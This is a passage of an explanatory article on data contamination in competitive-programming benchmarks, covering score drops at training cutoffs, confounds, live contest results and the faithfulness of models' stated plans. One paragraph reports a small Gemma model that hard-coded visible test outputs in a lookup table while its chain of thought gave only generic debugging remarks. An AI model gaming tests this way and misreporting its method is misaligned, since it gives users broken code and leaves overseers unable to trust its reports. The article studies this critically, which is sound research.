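| GPT-4o | Java, before and after cutoff | 52.0% | 32.8% |
| GPT-4o | Scala, before and after cutoff | 35.8% | 21.6% |

LiveCodeBench has only about 18 LeetCode problems per month, so small changes between months mean little, but chance can't explain DeepSeek's fall from 60% to almost zero. Harder problems can't explain much of it either, because GPT-4-Turbo, whose training cutoff came before the first of these contests, did about equally well throughout the period. DeepSeek's scores on AtCoder problems were also fairly stable. The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek's training data included many LeetCode solutions.

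But exposure doesn't always produce a drop in scores. The Claude 3 models' training data ran to August 2023 and could have included the earliest problems, but their scores showed no sharp change. In an experiment for *Olmo 3*, a model scored close to zero on a set of LeetCode problems whether or not its training data included leaked benchmark material.

GPT-4o's accuracy in OCaml and Haskell was low before and after its training cutoff. *Perish or Flourish?* attributes this to the small amount of OCaml and Haskell code in training data. If so, GPT-4o had mostly stored programs rather than ideas for solving the problems, since the ideas would have helped in Haskell too. A remembered Java program has to be translated for use in another language, unlike a remembered numerical answer such as 237. However, low accuracy before the cutoff also leaves less room for a drop after it.

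The advantage from leaked programming problems can also fade and return. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) added test problems to the training data of small models. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, leaked Python exercises from MBPP raised scores more sharply at first than leaked GSM8K problems did. Both gains faded with further training, but a gap reappeared after post-training. A base model that shows no advantage on old problems may therefore show one after post-training.

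### Other reasons for a drop

A model can score lower on new problems because the mix of problems has changed, even if it memorized none of the old ones. Zheng and colleagues had olympiad medalists label problems by the skills they require. Models did well on problems that standard techniques can solve, but most did much worse on those that require spotting something new. Suppose a model solves 80% of the first kind and 20% of the second. If standard problems make up 70% of an old set and 40% of a new one, its score will fall from 62% to 44%.

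Difficulty ratings don't fully solve this, because they measure how hard a problem is for people, and organizers may start choosing problems with AI in mind. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organizers of that year's AtCoder World Tour Finals picked an optimization problem meant to favor humans. If ordinary contests did the same, models would do worse on new problems than the human ratings predict.

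The tests can also change. In the Codeforces data that Roberts and colleagues used, the median length of a public test input grew from 18 characters before the cutoff to 38 afterward. The newest problems had also had little time to become popular on GitHub when the researchers counted mentions. Less variation in those counts would make any link between popularity and accuracy harder to detect.

Comparing old and new models on the same recent problems doesn't avoid these difficulties. *AlgoSkill* (2026) makes this comparison on 40 contest problems and acknowledges that the newer models' lead may reflect both greater ability and exposure to the problems.

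A steady score doesn't rule out recall either. A new problem may need only a standard algorithm that the model has seen in thousands of programs. Spiesberger and colleagues found near-equivalents of most CodeForces problems in Olmo 3's training data. Solving such a problem still shows that the model can recognize where the algorithm applies, which is a large part of what human contestants train for.

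Failures on old problems are easier to interpret. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) found that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did badly on some types of hard problem, even though the problems were public before the models' training cutoffs. Recall would normally have raised the scores, so they probably don't understate the models' ability to solve new problems of these types.

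### Whether current models still show a drop

The clear score drops all come from models released in 2024 or earlier. Newer benchmarks still supply recent problems for testing current models. *InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) contains 322 problems in which the program must ask the judge for information as it runs, and updates are planned twice a year. The models tested included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and even the most advanced had limited success. But there appears to be no published month-by-month comparison for the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether their scores still drop at the cutoff.

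Developers often avoid the question of contamination by reporting scores only on recent problems. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, used 454 LiveCodeBench problems published after its data cutoff of August 2024. This protects the score from contamination but leaves no score on older problems for comparison.

The original LiveCodeBench Pro results, from early 2025, cover 584 problems that Zheng and colleagues collected during contests, before solutions appeared online. The best model, o4-mini-high, solved 83% of the easy problems, 53% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, report an overall score of 83.8% for GLM 5.2. That model came out in 2026, long after the 2025 problems, so recall may have contributed to its score.

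Live contests are better evidence because no solutions to their problems exist yet. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) describes several of OpenAI's results, and Aliyeva's *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament* (2026) covers a win by the Japanese company Sakana AI. The table also includes the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for school students, and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC).

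| Contest | Date | AI system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Summer 2025 | OpenAI | Gold level, behind only 5 of 330 people |
| ICPC World Finals | September 2025 | OpenAI | Solved all 12 problems |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 | Reported January 2026 | Sakana AI | First, ahead of 804 people |
| AtCoder World Tour Finals, algorithms | July 2026 | OpenAI | Solved all 5 problems |
| IOI | 2026 | Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC | 535.4 of 600 points, against 498.27 for the best human |

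At the AtCoder finals, OpenAI's system had no internet access and solved two problems that defeated all 12 human finalists. One of the five problems took it about three hours, which doesn't look like retrieving a stored program. Sakana's agent won with a method the contest's designers had not expected. The 2026 IOI result is unofficial and nobody from the IOI supervised the run, but Ficek and colleagues ran their system before the problems became public.

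These systems often make many attempts. On the 2025 IOI problems, the general version of Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC scored 304 points with one program per problem, and 502 after five rounds of submissions with score feedback. A contest result can therefore show what the whole system can do on new problems, but it provides little evidence about any one chain of thought.

### Whether the plan produced the program

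Running tests shows whether a program works on those inputs but doesn't check the model's explanation. *ReCode* (2025) has a language model judge separately whether the described method is sound and whether the program follows it. A model that recalled a program and then described it accurately would pass both checks, so agreement between plan and program doesn't establish that the explanation is faithful. A mismatch is more informative because it shows that the plan did not produce the program, as when a model plans to use a Fourier transform but its program compares the strings digit by digit.

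Mismatches between a model's stated plan and its program may be common. *Pattern-Driven Evaluation of LLM Code Optimization* (2026) examined whether reasoning models made the speed improvements they had committed to in their chains of thought. The program lacked the promised improvement in 7% to 39% of cases, depending on the checking method. The two methods, a language model and a program that inspects code structure, agreed only slightly more often than chance, so the paper treats the range as exploratory. Some of the mismatches may be failed attempts to follow the plan.

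New problems don't prevent misleading explanations. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a small Gemma model that was rewarded for passing tests it could see. It often wrote a lookup table pairing the visible inputs with their expected outputs, while its chain of thought contained only generic remarks about debugging. Many of these programs failed hidden tests. The model took the outputs from the prompt, so it could have done the same on a problem published that day. Zheng and colleagues also found that models often gave confident but incorrect justifications for their programs on LiveCodeBench Pro.

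New problems can rule out a published program as the source of the model's answer. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used them to compare chains of thought on seen and unseen coding problems. Researchers could replace the method in a model's plan with a different one that also works, then have the model write the program. If the model followed the new plan on recent problems but kept returning to the published program on old ones of the same type and difficulty, recall would be the likely reason. The contests that supplied LiveCodeBench produced about 39 suitable problems a month, enough for a fairly precise comparison within a year.
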